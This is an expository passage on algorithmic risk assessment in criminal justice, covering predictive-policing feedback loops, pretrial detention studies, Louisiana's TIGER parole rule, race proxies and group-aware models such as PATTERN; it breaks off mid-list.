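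Retraining does not always converge on a stable model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does if small changes to the model have sufficiently small effects on the data and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. In the example above, an ε greater than 1 would make the gap grow with every round until it reached some limit. A later survey, *Performative Prediction* (2023), describes similar results for more complicated settings, including several developers who retrain at once. This theory takes the effect of predictions as given, so experiments are needed to find out how large ε is for a real court.

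### Simulated feedback in policing

Research on predictive policing shows how predictions could create a feedback loop just by changing which crimes police record. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) lists this research among the early special cases of performative prediction. In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated what would happen if police in Oakland, California, used the commercial program PredPol to look for drug crime. They took past incidents from police data and built a synthetic population of likely drug users from public health surveys. When the program learned from the crimes that officers discovered, its predictions drifted away from the true pattern of drug use and kept sending police back to the same neighbourhoods.

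*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses a simple model to prove why this can happen. One officer covers two neighbourhoods. An urn contains red balls for the crimes recorded in one neighbourhood and black balls for those recorded in the other. Every day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the neighbourhood of that colour. If he discovers a crime, he adds another ball of the same colour.

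If the neighbourhoods have equal crime rates, the share of red balls settles at a level that depends on the starting balls and on luck. With one ball of each colour at the start, every final share between 0 and 100% is equally likely, so the police may never learn that the crime rates are equal. If a patrol finds crime 10% of the time in one neighbourhood and 11% of the time in the other, the officer eventually spends almost all his time in the second.

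Ensign and colleagues then ran the model with Lum and Isaac's figures for Oakland. The two neighbourhoods with the most recorded incidents had 609 and 379, while their estimated daily drug offences were 3.69 and 2.82. The first should receive 56.7% of patrols in proportion to those offences, but in the simulations it eventually received 100%. A third neighbourhood, chosen at random, had only 7 recorded incidents although its estimated drug use was about two thirds of the first one's, so the police data were a poor guide to drug use before the loop began.

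This extreme result depends on the program learning only from crimes that officers discover. Residents also report crimes, and their reports do not depend on where the officer went that day. When Ensign and colleagues gave reported and discovered crimes equal weight, the urn still settled on the wrong share, but for the two busiest neighbourhoods their formula gives about 60%, fairly close to the correct 56.7%. This optimistically assumes that residents report crime at its true rate everywhere. Residents seldom report drug use, so the danger of runaway feedback is greater for drug use than for burglary.

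Ensign and colleagues propose correcting the data without changing the program. If police go to a neighbourhood 90% of the time, the department would leave out 90% of the crimes they discover there when it updates the data. In simulations, both the urn and PredPol then stayed near the correct shares. This result is not guaranteed if officers find a larger share of the crimes in one neighbourhood than in another.

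The model also assumes that patrols don't affect crime rates, though real patrols may prevent some crime. The closest field evidence comes from a randomised trial in Los Angeles, which Jeffrey Brantingham, Matthew Valasek and George Mohler reported in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018). They found no significant difference in the racial mix of arrests between days when officers followed the algorithm and days when they followed human analysts. Brantingham and Mohler helped to found PredPol. The trial covered burglary and car crime over a limited period, so it provides little evidence about drug policing over many years. The simulations also don't show that runaway feedback has happened in a real city.

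### What detention does to defendants afterwards

There is direct evidence on whether the way courts treat defendants changes their later lives. Simply comparing detained defendants with released ones would be misleading, because judges try to detain the riskier ones. Researchers instead use the fact that some courts assign cases to judges almost at random, so similar defendants are jailed or released depending on the judge. *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2021) reports that the most lenient fifth of judges in New York City released defendants at a rate nearly 25 percentage points higher than the strictest fifth.

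In *The Effects of Pre-Trial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment* (2016), Dobbie, Goldin and Yang applied this method to court and tax records from Philadelphia and Miami. Detention made conviction more likely, mainly because more defendants pleaded guilty. In the 2018 published version, release lowered the chance of conviction by about 14 percentage points and raised the chance of formal employment three to four years later by about 9 points. These estimates apply to defendants whose release depended on which judge they were assigned.

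The results on crime give less support to a loop. Dobbie and colleagues found that detention reduced missed court dates and crime before trial, and had no detectable effect on future crime overall. If detention prevents some offences now and leads to others later, the two effects can cancel out. But if a risk tool's two-year follow-up starts when a person leaves jail, its data will include the later offences and leave out the reduction in crime during detention.

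Detention can also raise a person's later risk scores without changing their behaviour. A guilty plea becomes part of the criminal record, and risk tools give that record a lot of weight. Someone who pleads guilty to get out of jail may look riskier at the next arrest than an identical person who waited at home until prosecutors dropped the case. The finding about guilty pleas therefore supports a feedback loop through criminal records more strongly than the finding about crime supports one through behaviour.

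Heaton, Mayson and Stevenson (2017), in *The Downstream Consequences of Misdemeanor Pretrial Detention*, studied misdemeanor defendants in Harris County, Texas. Their data covered over 380,000 cases from 2008 to 2013, according to the Prison Policy Initiative's *Findings from Harris County*. Detained defendants were 25% more likely to plead guilty than comparable defendants who were released, and 43% more likely to be sentenced to jail. After eighteen months, they also had about 30% more new felony charges and 20% more new misdemeanor charges.

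These figures come from comparisons that adjust for many differences between defendants. Heaton and colleagues found that adjusting for fewer differences, as earlier research did, exaggerates the harm of detention, so adjusting for even more might shrink the estimate further. They therefore ran a separate analysis based on the timing of cases, which affects whether defendants make bail but should have little to do with how risky they are. This analysis supported a causal effect of detention.

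After a lawsuit, Harris County abruptly began releasing more people on misdemeanour charges in 2017. Heaton (2022) treated this as a natural experiment in *The Effects of Misdemeanor Bail Reform* and found that new prosecutions fell by 6%. Releasing more people did not lead to more crime, at least for minor charges in this county. The results may differ from those in Philadelphia and Miami because the mix of cases was different. A few days in jail are long enough for someone to lose a job but too short to prevent much crime, whereas months of detention on a serious charge can prevent more.

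Detention widens a gap between groups only if courts also detain one group more often. Courts detain Black defendants more often than white defendants before trial, and Ludwig and Mullainathan cite an estimate that discrimination accounts for about two thirds of the difference in release. Part of this is statistical discrimination, in which judges treat race as evidence of risk, so a feedback loop can arise without an algorithm. But none of these studies traces its defendants into the data used to build a new risk tool, so the complete loop is inferred from links that were measured separately.

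Green concludes that a tool predicting only near-term crime will always make detention look better than release, because it leaves out how detention affects the person's later risk, health and family.

### What officials do when they receive scores

A score affects defendants only if officials act on it, and studies of real courts show that they do so unevenly. After Kentucky made a pretrial tool mandatory, release became more common for defendants with low and medium scores and less common for those with high scores, according to research that Green cites.

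In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Alex Albright studied race and bail decisions in the same state. A 2011 law had made release without cash bail the recommended default for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Judges overrode this recommendation more often for Black defendants at moderate risk than for similar white defendants. Judges in counties with larger white populations also changed their practice more. Both differences widened the racial gap in bail decisions, even among people with comparable scores.

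Virginia gave judges risk scores at sentencing. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that defendants with higher scores got longer sentences and those with lower scores got shorter ones. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending. One reason was that judges continued to treat young defendants leniently, although youth is among the strongest predictors of reoffending. Judges seem to have thought young people less to blame, and a person's risk of reoffending doesn't settle how much blame they deserve. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time.

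An experiment by Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan (2020) suggests that the same risk score can affect groups differently. They gave 340 judges a written case about a defendant who was either relatively poor or relatively well off, with or without a risk assessment. The assessment made judges less likely to choose incarceration for the better-off defendant and more likely to choose it for the poor one. The case was hypothetical, but each judge was randomly assigned a version of it, so the experiment gives good evidence that the assessment caused the change.

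Officials can also influence the score itself. Green describes a study in which practitioners played down risk factors for members of minorities who had committed minor offences, so that they would be rated low risk, and interpreted information so that people accused of sexual or violent offences would be rated higher risk. Such discretion can weaken or strengthen a feedback loop, depending on who benefits.

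One argument for risk scores is that judges make errors without them. Ludwig and Mullainathan report that judges release many high-risk defendants while jailing low-risk ones. In a 2018 simulation with New York City data, Jon Kleinberg and co-authors estimated that decisions based on an algorithm could cut the number of people in jail by about 40% without any increase in crime. That figure assumes that judges would follow the algorithm's recommendations. Ludwig and Mullainathan stress that a human makes the final decision, and that builders of algorithms often neglect how people will respond. The records from Kentucky and Virginia suggest that much of the possible gain can be lost when judges make the final decision.

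### Louisiana's parole rule

A 2024 Louisiana law barred anyone without a low-risk rating from parole, which took the decision away from officials for many prisoners. The rating comes from TIGER, short for Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry, a tool that the state's corrections department and researchers at Louisiana State University had built about a decade earlier. One of its creators told ProPublica that the aim was to find the prisoners at highest risk and give them counselling, addiction treatment and job training. The parole board began to consult the scores in 2018.

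In 2025 ProPublica reported that about 13,000 people, nearly half the state's prisoners, had moderate or high risk ratings, though some would have been ineligible for parole regardless of their rating. Experts told its reporters that no other state used scores to exclude prisoners from parole automatically. Most of the inputs concern the past, such as work history, age at first arrest, marijuana convictions and earlier parole revocations, and none reflect what a prisoner does in prison to rehabilitate himself.

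Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old who uses a wheelchair, was more than halfway through a 20-year sentence for drug offences. He had learned a trade, taken anger management classes and kept a clean disciplinary record. Two months before his parole hearing, the prison told him that his moderate risk rating made him ineligible. The score gives heavy weight to past parole violations, and decades earlier he had violated parole by drinking and staying out after curfew.

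Several of these inputs also record earlier decisions by officials. A parole revocation depends on the board as well as the parolee, and a marijuana conviction depends on where police look for drugs. Stevenson, the economist who studied Virginia, told ProPublica that using employment history in effect makes poor people less eligible for parole than wealthier ones. Civil rights lawyers expect the rule to disproportionately harm Black people, who make up nearly two thirds of Louisiana's prisoners. That is a reasonable expectation, but testing it would require ratings broken down by race.

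The rule also limits what anyone can learn about the tool's mistakes. Alonzo Allen had a moderate rating and a history similar to Alexander's when the board released him in 2021. Nearly four years later, he was sober and working full time as a truck driver, and he had not violated his parole. One success doesn't discredit a moderate rating, but if the state no longer paroles people with such ratings, it will stop collecting evidence on how they do on parole.

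Statistical checks on old data cannot replace evidence of how a new rule affects prisoners. LSU describes tenfold cross-validation of newer versions of the algorithm. Analysts using this method typically divide the data into ten parts, fit the model to nine and test it on the tenth. This guards against fitting the model to quirks of the sample, but all ten parts come from the same period, under the same policies.

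Louisiana's *RS 15:574.2* still requires a low-risk score for parole, along with a unanimous vote and three years without a major disciplinary offence. A separate law abolished parole, with a few exceptions, for offences committed since August 2024, so the score mainly affects people imprisoned for earlier crimes. The legislature has also created an exception for immigrants facing deportation. ProPublica reported that a special panel released nine of them in August 2025 without having to consider their risk scores.

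Parole has become rare. Verite News' *Louisiana paroles its lowest number of prisoners in 20 years* (2026) counted 185 releases in the two years after Governor Jeff Landry took office, compared with 858 in the two years before. The Louisiana Board of Pardons & Committee on Parole's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) shows a small recovery within that period, from 71 grants in 343 cases in 2024 to 114 in 391 in 2025. The board says the 2024 laws are not the only cause of the decline, because people convicted of violent crimes now make up over 55% of prisoners, up from about 43% in 2012. New board members and the unanimous-vote requirement probably contributed too. Between August and mid-December 2024, the board cancelled at least 70 hearings because of the score.

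Whether the rule will make its own predictions come true depends on how parole affects reoffending. State figures put the five-year recidivism rate at 22% for people released on parole and 40% for people released at the end of their sentences. If supervised release caused that difference, denying it to people with higher scores would increase their reoffending and make the tool look more accurate. But the board chose whom to parole, presumably favoring safer prisoners, so the difference in rates doesn't measure how much parole itself helped.

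Many of the prisoners the score excludes will still leave prison before their full sentences end, because state law gives them time off for good behaviour. In the 2025 fiscal year, the board began to review their risks and needs before release and to consider which supervision conditions might help them. This is closer to what TIGER's creators designed it to do.

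## What happens when race is left out of the model

Leaving race out of a risk tool to avoid discrimination does not necessarily remove racial differences in its scores. COMPAS never receives a defendant's race, yet Black defendants still get higher scores on average. The effect of leaving race out depends on how much the other inputs indicate about race, and on whether race would add predictive information to them.

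### When race was an open input

In 1926, prisoners in Illinois killed a deputy warden during an escape. Police found letters in his office showing that he and other officials had been selling parole. The governor appointed a commission to review the system, and one of its members, the Chicago sociologist Ernest Burgess, designed a tool to predict who would succeed on parole. According to *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* (Stevenson and Cox, 2026), the factors he considered included a prisoner's race or nationality, "mental age" and "social type", such as hobo or gangster. The finished tool gave equal weight to 21 factors. Illinois adopted it in 1933 and used versions of it for decades.

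Clark Tibbitts, Burgess's former research assistant, built a similar tool from the records of 3,000 young men paroled from the reformatory at Pontiac. It gave "white marks" for favourable facts and "black marks" for unfavourable ones. A prisoner got a black mark for being Black, and another for coming from or returning to a Black neighbourhood. If Tibbitts had removed race from the tool, the mark for neighbourhood would still have counted against many of the same men.

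Eleanor and Sheldon Glueck, a married couple at Harvard, left race out of their score for predicting recidivism. They followed 500 men released from the Massachusetts Reformatory and built the score from six factors covering the offence, criminal record, work habits and mental abnormality. Stevenson and Cox suggest that the Gluecks may have been more sensitive to prejudice because they were Jewish and had immigrant parents. Another possible explanation is that Massachusetts had few Black residents, but so did Illinois. The Gluecks still treated crime as a sign of inborn character. They believed that "inadequate biologic equipment" left some people unable to obey the law, and they wanted panels of medical experts to be able to confine dangerous people for life.

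Race seems to have disappeared from the tools as they spread beyond Illinois. Gross (2008), in *History, Race, and Prediction*, notes that most of the early academic models included it, but that few places outside Illinois used such models before the 1970s. The federal parole board introduced its Salient Factor Score in 1973. Hoffman and Beck (1974), in *Parole Decision-Making*, explain how they chose its nine items from 66 candidates. They rejected some items that predicted well, such as arrests that did not lead to a conviction, because using them seemed unethical. Race is not among the nine items, and they do not discuss it. The civil rights laws of the 1960s probably contributed to the change, but there is little direct evidence of the developers' reasons.

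Harcourt (2003), in *From the Ne'er-Do-Well to the Criminal History Category*, found that American criminal justice relied on fewer and fewer predictors over the twentieth century. By the end of the century, most statistical tools used mainly the offence and the person's prior record, and made little use of family or neighbourhood. This made the relation between criminal record and race more important.

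### How a model recovers what it is not given

A group-blind model can pick up part of the effect of group membership through its other inputs. Let G be 1 for members of group a and 0 for members of group b, and let X be 1 for people with a prior arrest. Suppose that in an invented county

P(Y = 1 | X, G) = 0.25 + 0.30X + 0.10G

A model that does not receive G can at best predict the average rearrest rate of people with the same X:

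P(Y = 1 | X) = 0.25 + 0.30X + 0.10 × P(G = 1 | X)

The formula replaces the person's group with the probability that someone with that record belongs to group a. If the groups are the same size, and 70% of group a and 30% of group b have a prior arrest, that probability is 0.7 for people with a prior arrest and 0.3 for people without one. This gives the following predictions.

| | True rate, group a | True rate, group b | Group-blind prediction |
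|---|---|---|---|
| Prior arrest | 65% | 55% | 62% |
| No prior arrest | 35% | 25% | 28% |

A prior arrest now adds 34 points to the prediction, although it raises the risk by only 30 points within each group. The other four points come from the association between prior arrests and group a.

The average prediction is 51.8% for group a and 38.2% for group b, a gap of 13.6 points. Of these, 12 points arise because more members of group a have a prior arrest, and prior arrests predict rearrest in both groups. The other 1.6 points come from the inflated weight. A developer can eliminate the 1.6 points, but not the 12, by fitting the model with G and then removing the group term.

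The true gap in this county is 22 points, so leaving G out reduces the predicted difference but does not remove it. With more inputs, such as postcode and employment, the model could estimate the probability of group membership more precisely and recover more of the group term.

### The perfect proxy

Davies and Douglas (2020), in *Learning to Discriminate*, call a combination of inputs a perfect proxy for race if it fully captures the correlation between race and recorded recidivism, so that adding race would not change anyone's risk classification. A traditional tool with a dozen inputs usually contains only an imperfect proxy. Davies and Douglas think a machine learning tool trained on far more data might find a perfect one.

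They define direct discrimination as treating someone less favourably partly on the basis of their racial group. Whether this includes using a perfect proxy depends on the meaning of "on the basis of". The phrase may require the concept of race to play a part in the process that leads to the treatment. A tool that used only addresses and criminal records would then not discriminate directly, provided nobody chose those inputs because of their link to race. Or it may be enough for race itself to play a causal part. If a man's race caused him to have the characteristics that make up the proxy, punishing him more harshly for them would then be direct discrimination.

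Davies and Douglas set this question aside. The causal reading, on which a tool discriminates directly if race plays a causal part in its scores, seems too broad because it does not require a perfect proxy. If an employer refuses to hire a man because he is Black, and a tool later counts his unemployment against him, race has played a causal part in his score. Nearly every risk tool would then discriminate directly. There would be little point left in distinguishing this from indirect discrimination, in which a rule harms one group more without using membership as a criterion. It is more natural to say that using a perfect proxy is not direct discrimination if nobody intended it as a proxy.

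That conclusion may not matter much morally. Davies and Douglas argue that using a perfect proxy could be about as wrong as using race openly, and they test this against several accounts of what makes discrimination wrong. On one account, discrimination is unfair because it penalises people for things they cannot control. This does not clearly make using the proxy less wrong than using race, since most tools already use facts people cannot control, such as age or a parent's crimes. On another account, discrimination is wrong because of its effects, such as the over-representation of one group among people with harsh sentences. A tool with a perfect proxy by definition classifies everyone as it would if it received race, so these effects are the same. Psychological harms such as humiliation could differ if people did not know about the proxy, but keeping it secret would itself be wrong.

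On a third account, discrimination is wrong because of the disrespect it expresses. In Davies and Douglas's example, the people of Springfield hate everyone from the neighbouring town of Shelbyville. Nobody in either town knows that everyone in Springfield is white and everyone in Shelbyville is Black, or that racism drove Black families out of Springfield generations ago. If the people of Springfield learn this and keep shunning Shelbyville, their behaviour takes on a racist meaning that it arguably lacked before. Davies and Douglas think it could be disrespectful in the same way to keep using a tool after people learn that it contains a perfect proxy for race, at least if officials do nothing about its effects. If Springfield were only slightly whiter than Shelbyville, the racist meaning would be much less clear.

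The example is persuasive because in it a person's town reveals their race. But the definition of a perfect proxy also covers cases where the inputs reveal little about race and race adds nothing to the prediction. In the earlier county where rearrest depended only on having a steady job, employment would count as a perfect proxy, even though nobody could reliably infer a person's group from it. A tool that gives every unemployed person the same score, whatever their group, does not seem to be a form of racial profiling. It may still be unjust for a different reason, if discrimination caused the unemployment.

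A more complete proxy can also help the group it tracks. Davies and Douglas imagine a group whose members are poorer than average, which raises their risk, but have stronger family ties, which lower it. A tool that measures only poverty will overstate their risk. One that measures both will give them lower scores, even though it reproduces the effect of race more closely.

### Criminal history as a proxy for race

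Almost every tool uses prior criminal history as an input. In *Risk as a Proxy for Race*, Bernard Harcourt (2010) objects that risk "has collapsed into prior criminal history", which has in turn become a proxy for race. He was responding to reformers who wanted to use risk scores to choose prisoners for early release. He expected this to worsen the racial imbalance in prisons, and proposed sending fewer people to prison instead. Harcourt (2015) adds that prediction has a "ratchet effect", which harms the job prospects and family lives of everyone in the groups rated higher risk.

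Skeem and Lowenkamp tested the claim about criminal history on the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA), the tool that federal probation officers use. It has fifteen items and gives up to 18 points. For the main analysis, Skeem and Lowenkamp matched each Black offender with a white offender by age, sex and type of offence. (The abstract gives a sample of 34,794, but the description of the method gives 33,074 after matching.)

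Black offenders scored 7.4 on average and white offenders 6.2, a gap of 1.1 points. Criminal history accounted for 66% of the gap, and education and employment for another 28%. Drug and alcohol problems, social networks and attitudes contributed very little. In the larger unmatched sample of 48,475 people, the gap was 1.9 points. Black offenders in that sample were younger and more often male, so matching removed part of the difference that officers would see in practice.

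Skeem and Lowenkamp conclude that criminal history is not a proxy for race. They use a strict definition, in which a proxy predicts an outcome only because it is correlated with a stronger predictor. Criminal history would therefore be a proxy for race only if race were the stronger predictor, but race had a correlation of just 0.05 with a later violent arrest, compared with 0.21 for criminal history. They instead call criminal history a mediator, meaning that it is correlated with race and accounts for much of the relation between race and later arrest (an estimated 76% for violent arrests).

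Black and white offenders' PCRA scores overlapped by 86.5%, which is good evidence that the tool is not a proxy for race. If the groups were the same size, guessing a person's race from the total score would be right only about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The tool also predicted arrest fairly similarly in both groups. Among people rated moderate risk, 16% of Black offenders and 14% of white offenders had a new violent arrest.

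But Harcourt's prediction about prisons does not depend on the strict definition of a proxy. Suppose a prison holds 1,000 Black and 1,000 white prisoners whose scores follow bell curves with the averages and spreads in the matched sample, and it releases everyone who scores 5 or less. About 28% of the Black prisoners and 41% of the white prisoners would leave. The Black share of those remaining would rise from 50% to about 55%, so a modest difference in scores is enough to produce the effect he feared. The policy would also free about 280 Black prisoners, so whether someone supports it may depend on whether they care more about the number of Black people in prison or the imbalance. Lowenkamp advises against using the PCRA for release decisions without further research, because its developers did not design it for that purpose.

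The effect of risk tools on the imbalance depends on what they replace, so Harcourt's claim that they would "unquestionably" aggravate it is too strong. Skeem and Lowenkamp point out that many sentencing guidelines already count criminal history. In data from four jurisdictions, the gap between Black and white offenders in guideline scores for criminal history was 0.19 to 0.29 standard deviations, compared with 0.34 for the PCRA's total score. Replacing the guideline scores with the PCRA might change little.

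The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Skeem and Lowenkamp accept that relying heavily on criminal history at sentencing will add more to racial disparities than relying on other strong predictors. They warn officials against limiting a tool to criminal history on the grounds that it seems less controversial than employment or education. They argue that broader tools predict better and produce scores that tend to be less correlated with race.

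They also reject the suggestion that biased arrest records merely predict biased arrests. They first point out that criminal history predicted violent arrest about equally well for Black and white offenders. That alone would not rule out bias. If police were as likely to over-arrest one group after the assessment as before it, old arrests could still predict new ones well in both groups. Their better evidence is that similar tools also predict offences that people admit to or that others report.

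### How little accuracy changes

In Broward County, adding race to a recidivism model made almost no difference to its accuracy. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, fitted logistic regressions to the county's data with and without race. The model without race misclassified 33.0% of defendants, and the one with race misclassified 32.8%.

Dressel and Farid (2018) found much the same for human judgement in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*. They recruited people online to predict whether Broward defendants would be arrested again within two years, based on short descriptions that gave each defendant's age, sex, charge and criminal history. They told 400 participants the defendants' race and withheld it from another 400. The majority prediction for each defendant was right 66.5% of the time among participants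 who knew the defendants' race and 67.0% among those who did not. Withholding race also did not remove the racial difference in errors. Participants who did not know the defendants' race wrongly predicted rearrest for 37% of the Black defendants who were not arrested again and 27% of the white ones.

So a county that leaves race out of its model loses little accuracy by this measure. But the measure is crude because it counts only whether a person falls on the right side of a cut-off. In the invented county with the 62% and 28% predictions, a cut-off of 50% would flag everyone with a prior arrest and nobody else, whether or not the model received G, so both models would misclassify 33% of people. Yet the group-blind model overstates the risk of group b members with a prior arrest by seven points, and a court with a cut-off of 60% would detain them because of that error.

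Equal accuracy also doesn't explain why race added so little. The other inputs may have reproduced its effect, or there may have been no effect to reproduce. A developer can investigate the first possibility by trying to predict race from the inputs, as in the PCRA calculation. The fifteen separate items might predict race better than the total score does, though.

### Removing the proxies as well

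To reduce the remaining gap in scores, a developer can drop every input noticeably correlated with race. This makes predictions less accurate, because many of the best predictors are correlated with race. In an early estimate, *Guideline-Based Justice* (Joan Petersilia and Susan Turner, 1987) found that leaving out such inputs reduced the accuracy of recidivism predictions by 5 to 12 percentage points. In the invented county, dropping prior arrests would leave the model with no inputs. It would give everyone the overall rate of 45% and flag nobody at a cut-off of 50%, so it would misclassify 45% of people instead of 33%.

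James Johndrow and Kristian Lum propose altering the inputs instead of discarding them. Their method, in *An Algorithm for Removing Sensitive Information* (2019), works roughly as follows for an input such as the number of prior arrests:

1. Find where the person ranks within their own racial group.
2. Find the number of arrests at the same rank among all defendants together.
3. Use that number in place of the real one.

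A Black defendant with six arrests and a white defendant with four might both be at the 80th percentile of their groups. If the 80th percentile for all defendants is five arrests, the model treats both as having five. The method then adjusts the next input in the same way, taking account of those already adjusted, because a combination of inputs could otherwise reveal race even if no single one did. A model fitted to the altered data produces scores that are statistically independent of race, so equal shares of each group fall above any cut-off.

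Johndrow and Lum applied the method to data on people's criminal histories at the time of sentencing. The predictions still differed by race when race was omitted, but their method removed the disparity with little loss of overall accuracy. The loss can be larger when the groups differ more or the inputs are coarse. A yes-or-no input doesn't rank people who have the same answer, so the method has to change some answers at random. In the invented county, it would delete the prior arrest from the records of two in seven of the group a members who have one, and add one to the records of two in seven of the group b members who don't. Half of each group would then have a prior arrest on file, and the model would misclassify 41% of people.

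The model would also be less well calibrated. Among the people it flags in that example, 65% of group a and 43% of group b would be arrested again, so the same label would imply a different chance of rearrest in each group. Whether this is a defect depends on how much of the original difference came from recording and how much from offending.

Judging people against their own group is an old idea. In the 1930s, Ferris Laune, who ran Burgess's tool in the Illinois prisons, worked with two prisoners on a list of traits that might predict failure on parole. According to Stevenson and Cox, one trait was stupidity, and the proposal was to measure it against the average intelligence of the prisoner's race. The adjustment resembles Johndrow and Lum's, and the arithmetic does not depend on any view about why the groups differ. Laune was a member of the American Eugenics Society, while Johndrow and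 Lum were trying to remove the effects of bias from the data.

Dropping correlated inputs lets a court score defendants without knowing their race, but Johndrow and Lum's method requires the court to know each defendant's race to find their rank within their racial group. Two people with the same record can then receive different scores because they belong to different groups. Critics of racial classification object to this, and American law often restricts it.

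## The case for letting the model see group membership, and the objections

Supporters of group-aware models argue that the same record often means different things for people in different groups. If police record a larger share of one group's offences, two past arrests indicate less offending in that group than in others, and a group-blind model will overstate its members' risk. Critics who object to giving two people with the same record different scores assume that the record means the same thing for both.

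Nyarko, Goel and Sommers, in *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning*, give the example of car insurers, which commonly use speeding tickets to set prices. If traffic police discriminate against Black and Hispanic drivers, they will get more tickets for the same driving, and insurers will overestimate those drivers' risk of crashing.

The full argument for group awareness has five premises:

1. The same input can indicate different levels of risk in different groups.
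2. A group-blind model gives one estimate to everyone with the same inputs, which averages over the groups.
3. That average can be too high for members of a disadvantaged group.
4. The recorded outcome does not carry the same distortion as the inputs.
5. A more accurate score is worth the cost of treating people with the same record differently.

Mathematically, a model that isn't given group membership averages over groups. Whether that average harms a disadvantaged group, and whether the outcome is sound, depends on the tool and its data. How to weigh accuracy against equal treatment is a moral question.

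### Two arrests in two groups

Feature bias is a group-dependent gap between a recorded input, such as prior arrests, and what it stands for, such as past offending. Suppose that police make an arrest for one in four past offences by each member of group A and one in two by each member of group B. Two arrests then imply eight past offences for a member of A and four for a member of B. If each past offence adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a new offence within two years, the A member's risk is 40% and the B member's is 20%.

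If equal numbers in each group have two arrests, a group-blind model gives them all a risk of 30%, which is ten points too low for A and ten too high for B. A court that detains everyone above 25% would detain all of them. A group-aware model could learn that each arrest adds 20 points of risk in A and 10 in B, and the court would then release the members of B. Real arrest counts are a much rougher guide to what a person has done than in this example, so the two estimates would usually be closer together.

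The same input can indicate different risks in different groups, even when it is recorded accurately. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) fitted two models of diabetes risk to national survey data on 18,000 American adults. The blind model used only age and body mass index, and the other also used race and ethnicity. They assumed that screening is worthwhile above a risk of 1.5%. For a slim Asian patient of 30, the blind model estimated a risk of 1.15%, although close to 2% of Asian patients with that estimate had diabetes. Overall, the blind model would fail to screen nearly 14% of Asian patients who could expect to benefit. It would also screen about 9% of white patients for whom the costs outweigh the benefits, so leaving out race led to worse decisions in both groups.

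### When the outcome is distorted too

The arrest example assumed the model learned from every new offence, but a real tool learns from new arrests. The table shows what a group-aware model would predict for the same two people, whose true risks are 40% and 20%, under different recording patterns.

| Share of new offences that police record | Prediction for A member | Prediction for B member |
|---|---|---|
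| All of them in both groups | 40% | 20% |
| One in four in A, one in two in B | 10% | 10% |
| One in four in A, three in four in B | 10% | 15% |

If police record new offences at the same rates as old ones, the two distortions cancel out, and the aware model gives both people the same score, just as a blind model would. If the difference in policing has grown, the aware model builds that bias into its predictions and gives the B member a higher score, although that person is half as likely to offend.

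Chohlas-Wood and colleagues found this label bias in their diabetes data. When they counted people as diabetic only if a doctor had diagnosed them, without also using the survey's blood tests, the trained model underestimated everyone's risk. The errors were worst for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, probably because they had less access to doctors. Giving the model race and ethnicity did not correct the error.

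The argument for letting the model see group membership is therefore strongest when the outcome depends less on police decisions than the inputs do. Insurers can learn about crashes from claims, and courts can record missed hearings themselves. Arrests for violence are a better outcome to predict than arrests for drug possession, for the reasons given earlier, but they are still imperfect.

### Models for women and men

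Using sex is easier to justify than using race. In Broward County, women whom COMPAS rated high risk were rearrested less often than men with the same rating. New America's *Designing Equitable Algorithms for Criminal Justice Reform* notes that women there are significantly less likely to be rearrested than men with similar characteristics, so a tool that treats women the same as men can expose them to unnecessary detention. Some jurisdictions use sex-specific tools for this reason. Such a tool can add a term for sex or use a separate model for each sex, which lets the weight of every input differ by sex.

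Label bias could affect this comparison too. If police are more lenient with women, part of the difference in rearrest rates arises because women's offenses are recorded less often. Correcting the scores for sex would also raise men's scores, since tools that ignore sex tend to underestimate men's risk.

Correcting scores for group membership does not always favour the disadvantaged group. Black defendants in Broward County were rearrested slightly more often than white defendants with the same risk label, so correcting the scores for race, as a county might for sex, would raise Black defendants' scores a little. Anyone who supports sex-specific models purely because they are more accurate would have to accept that result or explain why race is different.

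### PATTERN and its errors by race

The US Bureau of Prisons uses separate models for men and women in PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs). Under the First Step Act of 2018, federal prisoners can earn early release by taking part in programmes intended to reduce reoffending, but only if their PATTERN scores are low enough. The inputs include criminal history, education, disciplinary incidents in prison and completed programmes, but all the models exclude race.

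In a December 2021 review, the Justice Department compared PATTERN's predictions with what prisoners did after release. The philosophers Purves and Davis (2022) report PATTERN's errors relative to white prisoners in *Criminal justice algorithms*.

| | General recidivism | Violent recidivism |
|---|---|---|
| Black men | 2–3% too high | 4–5% too low |
| Black women | 6–7% too high | 1–2% too low |
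| Native American men | 12–15% too low | 2% too low |

The tool also overpredicted general recidivism by 2–6% for Hispanic prisoners and by 7–8% for Asian men. Separate models for men and women had not removed these differences.

PATTERN overpredicts general recidivism for Black prisoners, which fits the feature-bias argument. The overprediction may be larger than the review suggests, since arrests for minor offences probably overstate how often Black people reoffend. The results for violence do not fit the argument. If Black prisoners' records exaggerate their past offending, and arrests for violence are a fairly sound measure of violent reoffending, PATTERN should overstate their risk of violence, but it understates that risk. This may be because race also carries information about conditions missing from prisoners' files, such as unemployment, whose effect can outweigh feature bias. A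 race-aware version would therefore tend to lower Black prisoners' general scores and raise their violent ones.

Purves and Davis argue that including race could help Black prisoners without harming white ones, because one prisoner's release doesn't prevent another's. They are right about that, but refitting a model can raise the scores of anyone whose risk the old model understated. In the arrest example, the A member's score rises from 30% to 40%.

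### Fitting with race and scoring without it

Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, develop the idea of fitting a model with race and then ignoring it when scoring defendants. Their aim is to remove the inflated weights that a group-blind model gives to inputs correlated with race. The method has three steps:

1. Fit the model to past cases using every input, including race.
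2. Keep the resulting weights.
3. Score each new defendant on their real answers, but enter the same value for everyone's race, namely the average across the population.

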